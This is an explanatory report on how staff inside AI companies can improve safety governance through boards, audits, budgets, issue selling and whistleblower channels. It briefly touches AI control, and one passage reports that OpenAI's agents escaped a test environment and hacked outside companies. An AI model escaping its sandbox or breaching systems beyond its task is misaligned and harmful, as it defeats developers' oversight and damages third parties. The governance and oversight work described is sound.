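# Improving AI Safety Governance in Companies That Already Have Boards, Budgets and Audits

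## What a company's board, management, budget and audits already do

Corporate governance is the set of bodies and rules that determine who may commit a company's money, who answers for its mistakes, and who checks the people in charge. In a company that builds or uses artificial intelligence (AI), safety governance determines who assesses what an AI system might do, who may accept the risk, who may stop the work, and who checks those decisions. Few companies start it from nothing, because a firm of any size already has a board of directors, a yearly budget, some form of audit and some routine for handling things that go wrong. Most of these were set up for reasons unrelated to AI.

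Employees far from the top of a company can rarely redesign its board, management, budget or audit processes, but they can sometimes change what directors read before a meeting, which work a budget line funds, what auditors test, and what staff treat as an incident.

### Who may decide what

The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves strategy and the largest commitments, and oversees management without running the day-to-day business. Many directors are non-executives, who hold no management job in the company and work part-time. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) points out that they depend heavily on what the executives tell them. Boards also split their work among committees. The audit committee, which has a majority of non-executives, hears from the auditors, and the risk committee, if there is one, hears from the chief risk officer.

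The board gives the chief executive broad powers within limits. The chief executive delegates parts of them to other executives, who delegate smaller parts to managers, often through a written schedule of who may sign for what sum. Schuett assigns the lowest level of responsibility for risk at an AI developer to the lead of a single research project, the next to the managers of wider research or product areas, and the highest to the executive in charge of research or products. He advises against splitting the highest level between several executives, because sharing responsibility weakens it.

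Information passes up to the board in stages, and a good deal of it can be lost on the way. A test result becomes an entry in a risk register (a running list of known risks), the entry becomes a coloured square on a chart, and the chart becomes a page in the board's papers.

People have limited authority, as the term is used here, if they can make proposals, document concerns and escalate them to someone with the authority to act, but cannot approve a release or a budget. They include the researcher who ran a worrying test, the engineer who maintains the monitoring, the analyst who keeps the risk register, and the middle manager. Each of them controls something, even if only the wording of a finding or the first draft of a budget request, but none can overrule an executive who wants to go ahead with a release.

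### The three lines model

Companies usually divide risk work using the three lines model, best known in the version from the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. Suppose a team is training an AI model that finds software flaws better than its predecessor did, so outsiders might use it to break into networks. The training team is the first line. It owns the risk, meaning it must measure how well the model finds flaws, build the safeguards and report what it found.

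A safety or risk team, the second line, provides expertise and challenges the first line's work. It might object, for example, that the testers gave the model too few tools and that a determined attacker would get more out of it. Internal audit, the third line, checks the work of the first two. Its auditors pull the records of the last few releases and check whether the tests ran before the release decision, whether anybody answered the safety team's objections, and whether the promised safeguards exist in the product. They report to the board's audit committee, independently of management.

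European rules for AI developers follow much the same division. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet the AI Act. Signatories are expected to assign four kinds of responsibility: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (an evidence-backed statement that a process works as claimed). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, rates AI developers twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares each company's arrangements with these provisions.

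The model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75% of respondents reported that their organisation followed it. Its popularity is weak evidence that it works, and Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Randomised trials are hardly feasible, and every company sets the model up differently. The existing evidence concerns only internal audit.

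Critics also object that first-line teams are rewarded for shipping, while second-line teams sit close to them, sometimes lack the skill to challenge them, and see only what the first line chooses to show. They add that putting several people in charge may leave no one responsible. Schuett takes these as reasons to set the model up carefully and still thinks it is worth having, though he admits that his case rests on plausibility. The model is a useful map of who does what, but nobody has shown that adopting it makes an AI company safer.

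### Audits and model evaluations

The word "audit" is ambiguous in AI because researchers also use it for tests of a model. A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can write a working exploit or whether it deceives its users. Internal audit is a unit inside the company that examines controls, meaning any rule, check or technical barrier that should prevent, detect or limit a harm. A safety team that tests its own company's model is doing a model evaluation, not internal audit. An external auditor is an outside party that examines the company's controls or models and reports its findings.

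An external audit can differ greatly from an evaluation. In its frontier safety policy (this report's term for a developer's published rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards), Anthropic commits to hiring an outside reviewer about once a year to examine whether the company followed its main procedural commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, the review covers compliance with procedure but not the substance of the outcomes.

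A sound evaluation can also come too late to be of much use. OpenAI told the Institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Even if the testing was excellent, its timing is something for an auditor to examine.

### Budgets, incidents and the four levers

Most large companies start budgeting some months before the financial year begins. The finance department sends out assumptions and targets, and teams request staff and money. At an AI developer, they also request compute, the processor time used for both training and safety testing. Executives weigh the requests against each other, and the board approves the total. Companies reallocate some money in reviews during the year, but a late request has to compete with commitments already made.

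The EU code asks signatories to give the people responsible for risk adequate staff, money and compute. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer must ensure that the Director of Alignment and Risk has all three. At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the allocation of sufficient resources. The Future of Life Institute's descriptions of these two duties include no specific amounts.

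An incident process starts when a person or a monitoring system notices something wrong. Whoever is on duty judges how serious it is, a lead coordinates the effort to contain it, and someone informs the executives and, if the law requires it, the authorities. Afterwards, reviewers look for causes and assign repairs. Anthropic grades what its staff notice. An "AI Event" may turn out to be an incident, or a critical safety incident, once the security or safeguards team has investigated.

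These arrangements give a company four ways to influence AI safety. Board oversight determines which risks directors see and who has to accept them. Budget allocation determines whether safety work can happen, and the scope of audits determines whether anyone independent reviews it. Incident response determines how quickly the company contains failures and whether it learns from them.

### Three starting points

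Listed technology companies usually have mature audit functions that do little work on AI. Schuett found in 2022 that the big technology firms all seemed to have internal audit, but their risk teams worried mostly about lawsuits and reputation. Young AI developers had plenty of people who understood the models, but usually had neither a dedicated risk team nor an internal audit team. He wrote that the big firms need to "bring AI to internal audit", while the young developers need to "bring internal audit to AI".

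His description of the young developers is four years old. OpenAI now has a safety advisory group as its second line and a safety committee on its board, but its safety policy still includes no role for internal audit. Google DeepMind fits neither description neatly because it is a research laboratory inside a listed parent company, Alphabet.

Many firms that mainly use AI rather than build it, such as banks, hospital groups and retailers, have established risk and audit routines. In a 2021 survey of audit heads in Austria, Germany and Switzerland that Schuett cites, 96% of financial institutions had adopted the three lines model. But these firms tend to lack people who can judge an AI model, and they usually cannot inspect or retrain the models they buy. They control AI through the purchase contract, limits on use, human checks on the output and the ability to switch the system off.

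What an employee should ask for depends on what the company already has. At the listed company, adding AI releases to the existing audit plan may be enough. At the young developer, the employee may first have to explain what internal audit is. At the bank, the gap could simply be that no one on the audit team can read an evaluation report.

### What AI developers have in place

The table below lists the arrangements that five frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) had published by June 2026. It draws on the evidence the Future of Life Institute collected.

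| Developer | Who decides on a release | Who advises or challenges | Audit | Board level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer approves; chief executive has the last word on whether the risk assessment is adequate | The same officer | Outside review of procedure, about yearly | Board and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision; both must approve in one special case |
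| OpenAI | Company leadership | Safety Advisory Group, which leadership can overrule | Outside security audits for models of high capability | Safety and Security Committee, which can reverse a decision |
| Google DeepMind | No named role | No risk officer; an earlier version of the policy gives periodic review to a safety council | None in the policy | No named committee |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Internal governance function, periodically | None in the policy | Board oversees compliance; no stated power over releases |
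| xAI | No named role | Risk owners, but no advisory body | None in the policy | No named body |

Anthropic's policy requires the board and the trust to approve the risk report only when the company relies on the argument that its models add little to the danger that competitors already pose. The table also shows that some roles overlap. At Meta, the director who carries out the risk assessment may also approve the release, and at Anthropic one officer both approves and oversees.

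Stop authority is the recognised right of a named person or role to halt a training run, test or release. It is harder to find. The Institute notes that it remains unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, against criteria from older high-risk industries. The median score for risk governance was 20%, and Anthropic had the highest at 49%. The policies were much more developed on how companies make decisions than on how they check them. Nine of the twelve scored at least 50% for stating how they decide whether to go ahead, but seven scored zero on internal audit, where the highest score was Microsoft's 50%. A company that copied the best provision from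 each of its peers would reach 75% for risk governance, so most of the shortfall is in provisions that at least one company has already written.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 indicators, which use criteria matching those of Stelling and colleagues, already showed this pattern. Anthropic scored 25% for involving internal audit in AI governance, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored zero. For having a board committee that oversees risk decisions, OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic 25% and the other three zero.

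Individual scores are less reliable than the overall pattern. xAI scored 75% in July 2025 on whether it had clearly defined risk owners. In the paper by Stelling and colleagues that December, it scored 25%. xAI had revised its policy in August, but Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that their scoring involves subjective judgement.

The latest grades for governance and accountability, from July 2026, are B for Anthropic, C for OpenAI, C- for Google DeepMind, D+ for Meta, D- for Alibaba Cloud, and F for xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+ and xAI a D. Three of the four indicators behind the governance grade concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure. Audit and decision rights count towards a separate grade for safety frameworks, where Anthropic has a B-,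 OpenAI a C+ and xAI a D. A change of a third of a grade means little, because each member of a small expert panel decides how to weigh the indicators.

All these ratings are based largely on public documents. Only five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, and the Institute cannot verify what companies claim. Its evidence also ends on 3 June 2026, before September's voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

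A zero in the July 2025 scores also has a narrow meaning. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explained that in ratings by SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the criteria, a zero marks a principle that the company's policy does not mention. Alphabet, for example, has an internal audit function, regardless of what Google DeepMind's policy omits. An employee may be able to find out by asking whether those auditors have ever examined the release of a frontier model, but an outside rater usually cannot.

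## How staff without formal authority get a safety proposal adopted

An employee can ask in one email whether internal audit has ever examined a model release. To get the next release examined, they have to persuade someone with the authority to change the audit plan. Management researchers use the term "issue selling" for what employees do to get senior managers to attend to a problem and act on it. Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford proposed a theoretical model of issue selling in 1993. "Moves that Matter", which they published with colleagues in 2001, compared that model with what managers in one organisation remembered doing.

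MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* draws on 82 accounts from 42 mid-level managers at a nonprofit hospital. The managers described times when they had tried to direct top managers' attention to an issue, such as an outdated practice, a budget or patient safety, and included attempts that failed. The study sorts their moves into packaging, involvement and process. Packaging was how they presented the issue, for example as a business plan or as part of a goal the hospital already had. Involvement meant bringing in peers and superiors, formally or over coffee. Process included using official channels, learning the subject before speaking up, and judging when to press and when to wait.

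All the accounts came from managers at one hospital, who gave their accounts after they knew how each attempt had ended. A manager whose request succeeded may credit the business plan when the request was approved because the hospital had money that year. The study therefore records what experienced people believe works, but it cannot show how much any single move improves the odds.

### From a complaint to a request

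Staff can most easily win support for a proposal that closes a gap between a company's own rule and its practice, which organisational researchers call decoupling. If the safety policy requires certain tests to finish before a release decision, and the records show that they did not, the employee is asking the company to do what it already said it would do, so nobody has to accept a new principle. Where no rule exists, the employee has to argue for one, which takes more evidence and usually a more senior decision.

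Good evidence for a safety proposal is often modest. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations whose work touched on the fairness and accountability of AI products. One had taken screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and shared them with key colleagues. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use.

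Most of the interviewees (21 of 26) were in the United States, and other interviewees had recommended many of them, so the sample leans towards people who already had a network. The interviews date from late 2019, and much of what the participants described, though not all, no longer applies at the largest developers.

One participant reported that new concerns repeatedly raised the question "Whose job is this?" Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta can now look up who is responsible for release decisions, but the policies of Google DeepMind and xAI still don't name anyone.

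The right person to approach is the lowest-ranking one who can make the change without anyone else's approval, who may not be the person named in the policy. The chief executive can fix a queue for test machines, for example, but will probably pass the request to a manager, who then wonders why nobody came to them directly. To find the right person, it helps to know who approved the last change to the procedure and whose budget would pay for the next one.

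### Framing, allies and timing

Ashford later turned her research into advice with James Detert, another management professor. The University of Michigan's *Seven steps to selling your idea to the boss* reports that they advise managers to learn what their audience values, present data in the form their leaders prefer, control their anger, find allies, wait for the right moment and bring a specific fix along with the problem. Ashford says managers who use these tactics succeed more often than those who do not. The university's announcement includes no figures, and managers who use the tactics may also have better ideas, which could explain some of their success.

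Ashford and Detert also recommend framing an idea as a positive opportunity rather than a response to a threat. This is hard to do with safety proposals, which nearly always respond to a threat, but staff can still connect them to something the company wants. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed argued that fixing a problem before launch costs much less than fixing it afterwards. Others brought up bad publicity, asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found out.

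Staff can argue that a safeguard will save money or prevent bad press. Both arguments can work, but a manager who agreed to a safeguard because it saves money has no reason to keep it once it stops doing so, and many serious risks would never attract press coverage. It is safer to state the risk itself first, in one plain sentence, and then make the business case.

Many gaps exist because someone chose the current arrangement, often recently. Ashford and Detert's *Get the Boss to Buy In* describes an engineering manager at an energy company who wanted a safer and cheaper system for cleaning gas. His boss had picked the existing system only a year earlier. The manager mentioned that user reviews of the new technology had appeared only in the past several months, and he added a comparison based on similar plants, so his boss could change course without admitting a mistake. Similarly, if an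 AI developer's new model is unexpectedly good at a dangerous task, staff could cite that as a reason to change a testing schedule that may have been reasonable for the old model.

The most useful allies are the people who would have to do the extra work. If the product team's quality lead says the change is manageable, the decision-maker has one less reason to refuse. Colleagues can also catch errors in the evidence before the decision-maker sees them. Interviewees told Rakova and colleagues that their ability to settle ethical conflicts often depended on a network of people who trusted them. This makes it harder for new staff to get a proposal adopted than for long-serving staff.

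In *Reading the wind* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 1997), middle managers described what made them think the time was right to raise an issue. They most often named top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture. An employee can do little about either, but can choose when to make a proposal. A request for compute has a better chance before the yearly budget closes, and a request to the auditors has a better chance before they finalize their plan.

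Staff can try again after a safety proposal is refused. *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* follows staff at a high-tech manufacturer who spent six years trying to bring environmental concerns into the design of new manufacturing processes. Their tactics changed considerably, partly because they built up assets they could draw on and learned from earlier attempts. Some AI developers, such as xAI, are less than six years old, so their staff will have to learn faster. They can start by asking whoever refuses a proposal what would have changed the answer.

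People can agree to a proposal in a meeting and still not carry it out. Rakova and colleagues found that responsible-AI work commonly went undone because nobody was sure whose role it was. Before the meeting ends, somebody should write down who will make the change and by when, in a place where the team already tracks its commitments.

### A one-page proposal about rushed evaluations

Suppose a mid-level engineer at an AI developer maintains the software that runs tests for dangerous capabilities. She and her colleagues have complained at lunch for a year that "evaluations are rushed", without asking anyone to make a specific change.

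She goes through the records of the last six releases. Each had 20 planned tests, and 84 of the 120 (70%) had finished when the company decided to release. The full set takes five working days, but in four of the six releases her team received the final model less than three working days before the decision, because the product team kept it until its own quality checks were done. So tests go unfinished because her team gets the final model only after the quality checks, and the release manager sets that order.

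The engineer, her company and the figures are invented, but her page could look like this:

| Item | What the page contains |
|---|---|
| Problem | 36 of 120 planned safety tests were unfinished when the company decided to release. An unfinished test could have revealed a dangerous capability. |
| Change | The testing team receives the candidate model five working days before the decision. The decision paper lists any unfinished test and names the executive who accepts going ahead without it. |
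| Owner | The release manager, who already runs the release checklist |
| Cost | 64 processors for five days (7,680 processor-hours) and two days of staff time per release |
| Trial | The next three releases, with a decision on keeping the change two weeks after the third |
| Measure | Share of planned tests finished before the decision: 70% now, 95% as the target. The page also tracks days of delay. |

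The release manager owns the procedure, but the executive who approves the release still accepts the risk and must now do so by name. This requirement may be the more valuable half of the proposal. If the release manager refuses to give up five days, the engineer can still ask for the list of unfinished tests, which takes almost no work and leaves a record for the auditors.

A trial makes it easier to agree, since the release manager can back out after three releases. But the change can lapse unnoticed if the trial ends while everyone is busy with something else, so the page includes a date for the final decision.

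The measure also needs protection, because anyone could reach 95% by cutting the list to the ten quickest tests. Some practitioners in the study by Rakova and colleagues thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than having none. The engineer should therefore settle the list before the trial starts and have any removal recorded with a reason. Even then, the percentage won't measure how good the tests are.

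Before sending the page, she shows it to the product team's quality lead, who points out that a hardware failure caused one of the late handovers. She corrects the page, then takes it to the release manager in private, in a week when no release is due, and only afterwards to the planning meeting.

### How much a small group can ask for

The engineer's plan still requires a colleague to hand over a model earlier, which may be too much to ask at a careless company in a hurry. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research works on AI control, meaning safety measures designed to hold even if an AI system tries to get round them. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he imagines a developer where ten employees worry seriously about AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend (misalignment), while the rest of the company pays lip service to the risk.

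These ten employees have some freedom, because people at start-ups can often just build things. But they have little political capital, and can continue only while the company finds it easier to leave them alone than to fire them. Shlegeris concludes that their measures must use few resources and be very easy for others to comply with. If a measure makes somebody else's work harder, the company will undo it. The measures can be as complicated as the ten like, provided only their own team has to deal with the complexity.

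Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten staff with 3% of the company's compute. Commenters on the post argued about that number. In a company with about 1,000 researchers, ten people are 1% of the headcount, so 1% of the compute is a natural starting point. A commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to go higher thought the group could get more than its share, because many of its requests, such as monitoring how staff use the company's own models, would make sense for several reasons.

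A commenter called Rohin instead started at 1% and lowered it to about 0.3%. He reasoned that a safety team doesn't use a lot of compute and that its work should be worth less to such a company than other researchers' work. Another commenter said that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its former superalignment team, and that OpenAI later withdrew the promise.

For a hypothetical company with 100,000 processors, the estimates range from 300 to 3,000, and all of them are guesses. Rohin did not think the number mattered much, since he believed a group could do useful safety work with 0.3% of the processors.

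Rohin's main objection was that staff can do "approximately zero useful things" without changing everybody else's work. Production systems are complicated, and even asking a colleague for information takes up their time. Another commenter agreed and added that people in such companies move on as soon as something works, so the benefit of any later change has to outweigh the risk of breaking it. Someone replied that Rohin was generalising from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most. Rohin allowed that a team could monitor internal use of AI after the fact, especially if the same analysis gave the company information it wanted.

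Rohin's objection seems right if taken strictly, but it weakens the practical advice less, because burdens vary in size and the people making the proposal can do some of the work themselves. For example, the engineer's team could write the software that copies each candidate model into the test system, so the release manager would only have to grant permission once. The commenters also agreed that ten safety researchers picked at random would probably achieve little. At least some of them would need political skill, which one commenter considered unusual but not absent among people who work on AI safety.

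### Acting together

Employees can also act together. *Researchers United*, an article a venture capitalist wrote for Brookings in early 2025, argues that technical staff at AI developers have unusual power because so few people can do their work. A technologist had told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, though the number had since grown. In one of the article's examples, a board dismissed its company's chief executive, and staff got him reinstated by threatening to leave en masse.

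That episode shows that staff can force a decision when nearly all of them want the same thing and the company cannot replace them, but they might not do the same for a testing budget. The investor also concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop a release, and that the leaders control the money.

The largest recent case is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published on 28 July. An early copy had 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories warned that AI progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for a pause, but asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated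 AI development.

Senior company leaders backed the appeal. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists among the signatories Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the appeal.

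The open letter's wording allowed people with very different views to sign it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the drafters separated preparing to slow down from slowing down now, chose "pacing" over "pause", and left out the full extent of the dangers. Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam signed without knowing what form the pacing tools should take. The drawback of such broad support is that signing commits nobody to much.

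The companies' replies were friendly and general. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and that Anthropic was glad to see broad agreement on the need for such tools. Meta declined to comment. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, by Metz and Ghaffary, quotes Google only as saying it is committed to developing AI safely and securely. None of these statements included a change to a company's own board, budget, audits or incident process.

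Any effect of the letter on internal governance would be hard to isolate. The signatories addressed a government, so a company could agree with them fully without changing its own practices. Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI work. And Amodei signed the letter himself, so his company's support for it doesn't show that staff had persuaded him.

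The timing makes the letter's effect even harder to judge. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. Any tightening of controls at OpenAI after July 2026 could therefore have at least two causes, the letter and the breach, and the breach is the more obvious one.

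Staff at Google and OpenAI had made a more direct request in another letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reports that hundreds of them urged their own leaders to refuse the Pentagon permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. The leaders could grant that request themselves, and outsiders could compare their actions with the request. A staff letter on safety governance would be easier to follow up if, like the engineer's page, it named a decision, the person who has to make it and a date.

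### Who bears the cost

Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 did their responsible-AI work as volunteers outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Many volunteers on one interviewee's team did not know how to present this work in their performance reviews. Some risked their career progression to keep their companies out of trouble. A few described problems with stress, and some had left their organisations by October 2020, although the researchers do not claim that the work was the reason.

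Raising concerns is riskiest for people with little standing. Several interviewees said that others listened to their concerns because they were senior. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible-AI team had seen ethical problems, but more senior people made the decisions, and the data scientist said, "People weren't open for scrutinization." The analyst who keeps the risk register probably can't make an enemy and find another job within days, as a star researcher with a pay package worth millions can.

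Future job applicants may also be worse off. One commenter on Shlegeris's post worried that a company might decide that people concerned about misalignment constantly cause problems and stop hiring them.

Staff can reduce some of these burdens before they start. The engineer can include her own hours in the proposal, as she did with the two days per release, and ask her manager to make the trial one of her objectives for the year. She can also let the quality lead present the page, or put both their names on it, because a senior ally takes less risk in raising the problem than she does.

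Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed how a typical AI company might improve. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to the board, to be able to veto an AI system, with no one able to overrule a decision to stop. The participants had chosen to attend out of interest in the subject, and they were designing for an imaginary company. Still, a veto would spare employees much of the persuading, because they could stop a system without first convincing others. The groups added that employees would need whistleblower protection to use the veto. The engineer would also need that protection if her records showed that an executive had broken the company's safety policy, because careful framing would then do little to keep her safe.

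## How safety concerns reach people who can act on them

The release manager might reject the engineer's proposal. The company might then ship its next model while four of the 20 planned tests are still running, although its published safety policy requires all tests to finish before release. The engineer would then have a breach to report, and the people she would normally tell would include those who allowed it.

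### The route from an employee to a decision

The engineer's quickest option is to tell her line manager, who knows the system and could take the matter to the release manager the same day. But he may have agreed to the release date, which would give him a reason to wait for the last four results and hope they are harmless. Managers also soften what they pass on. "We shipped before four required tests had finished" can become "test coverage was lower than planned" one level up, and a line about evaluation capacity in a monthly report. All three versions are true, but an executive would learn only from the first that the company broke its own rule. The engineer can write the first version herself and ask her manager to forward it unchanged.

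She could also go to the safety team, which can judge what an unfinished test might have revealed, or to compliance, which checks that the company follows the law and its own rules. Compliance staff keep a record of each case and follow up on unanswered questions. Few of them can evaluate a model, so they ask an expert, who may have worked on the release. If they classify the report as a broken rule, somebody has to establish the facts, but if they classify it as a disagreement about risk, they can close the case once they learn that a senior person considered the matter.

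An anonymous channel hides an employee's name, but the details in her report can still identify her. If only three people can see the test logs, a report that quotes the logs narrows the search to those three. Leaving the logs out is safer for her but makes the report easier to dismiss. OpenAI (2026) warns in its Raising Concerns Policy that it might not be able to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague. Letting the investigator ask an anonymous reporter questions through the channel reduces this problem.

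In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) suggests that internal auditors, who have direct access to the board, could be a contact point for whistleblowers. He also warns that senior management can capture them, and that their value depends on whether they can recognise bad practices. Auditors who have never examined a model release may not see why particular tests matter. A new concern may also have to wait for the next audit plan.

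The board can overrule everyone below it, but it meets only a few times a year, so customers may have used the model for weeks before it next meets. Directors may also read only a summary, which might list six staff concerns and mark them all as resolved by management.

A concern reported outside the company can also reach a regulator that lacks clear power to act on it. The Institute for Law & AI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken the law. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports but has no clear power to make them change anything, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

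### Why employees stay silent

Many concerns never reach the line manager. The management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in "Organizational Silence" (2000) that the cause often lies in the organisation rather than in timid individuals. Managers who fear criticism, or who believe that staff are self-interested and that management knows best, discourage bad news. Staff then conclude that speaking up is pointless or dangerous.

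In 2003 the two researchers and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, of whom 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason they gave was fear of being seen as complainers or troublemakers. The sample is too small to estimate how common silence is, but it suggests people worry about their reputation as well as losing their jobs.

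Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School defines psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturer, she found that those with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for feedback and discuss errors.

For "Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice" (2007), James Detert and Ethan Burris surveyed 3,149 employees and 223 managers in a restaurant chain to test how managers affect whether staff speak up. They measured how open staff thought their managers were to ideas, how safe they felt speaking up, and how often staff suggested improvements. Staff who saw their managers as more open spoke up more, even after the researchers accounted for personality, job satisfaction and other differences. Feeling safe explained much of this link, and managers' behaviour mattered most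 for the best performers.

The study is large but not an experiment, and people whose ideas a manager already likes may rate that manager as open. Suggesting a better way to run a restaurant is also much less risky than reporting that an executive broke a safety policy. The study still gives AI developers a reason to look at individual managers, since a company-wide hotline does little for a team whose manager reacts badly to questions.

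Fear of retaliation is reasonable. In 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the people involved had first reported internally, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders. That figure is less alarming than it sounds because most people report internally first. They made up 75% of the SEC's successful cases in 2021. Employers also can't retaliate against someone for a report to a regulator that they don't know about.

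Staff at AI developers may not know where to take a safety concern. *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign text that asks developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders and reports that many employees do not know, understand or trust their company's channels. It may overstate the problem, because the campaigners have an interest in finding it and people who distrust a company may be more willing to talk to them.

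### What California law gives employees

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) created the state's first AI-specific protections for these employees. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose yearly revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI found that OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both thresholds. Other companies have probably met them since, as training runs and revenues have grown.

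The strongest protection belongs to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop them from making certain disclosures or punish them for doing so. The protection covers disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not disclosures to newspapers.

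The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the state's frontier AI transparency act, which SB 53 created.

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The Institute for Law & AI worries that employees will stay silent because nobody can calculate in advance whether a new kind of failure would cause more than 50 casualties.

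The engineer has an easier route. A large frontier developer must comply with its own published safety framework, so releasing a model before the required tests finish could itself be a violation. She would not have to show that anyone might die. She would not have to be a covered employee either, because California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the government or to a suitable person inside the company. The exact wording of a frontier safety policy therefore matters to staff, because a skipped test is much easier to report as a violation if the policy promises to finish the tests before release than if it promises to test "as appropriate".

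Large frontier developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report these dangers or violations anonymously. Each month, the company must tell the employee who made the report the status of the investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person, although the law does not expressly forbid doing so.

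If an employee sues, she must first show that her report contributed to how the company treated her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can award her lawyers' fees and order the company to stop that treatment while the case continues.

SB 53's whistleblower protections have considerable gaps. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that legislators removed contractors from the protections, although developers often hire contractors to test models. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel but reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest suspicion without reasonable cause and then loses her anonymity could therefore have no claim under the law. The state's fine for retaliation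 is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, so deterrence depends mostly on the threat of a lawsuit. *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, published by the San Francisco Public Press, quotes a critic who had wanted broad, standard provisions and complained that the final version covers only certain staff and certain threats.

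A federal law could close some of these gaps. U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, including when they report a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger that AI may pose to public safety. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

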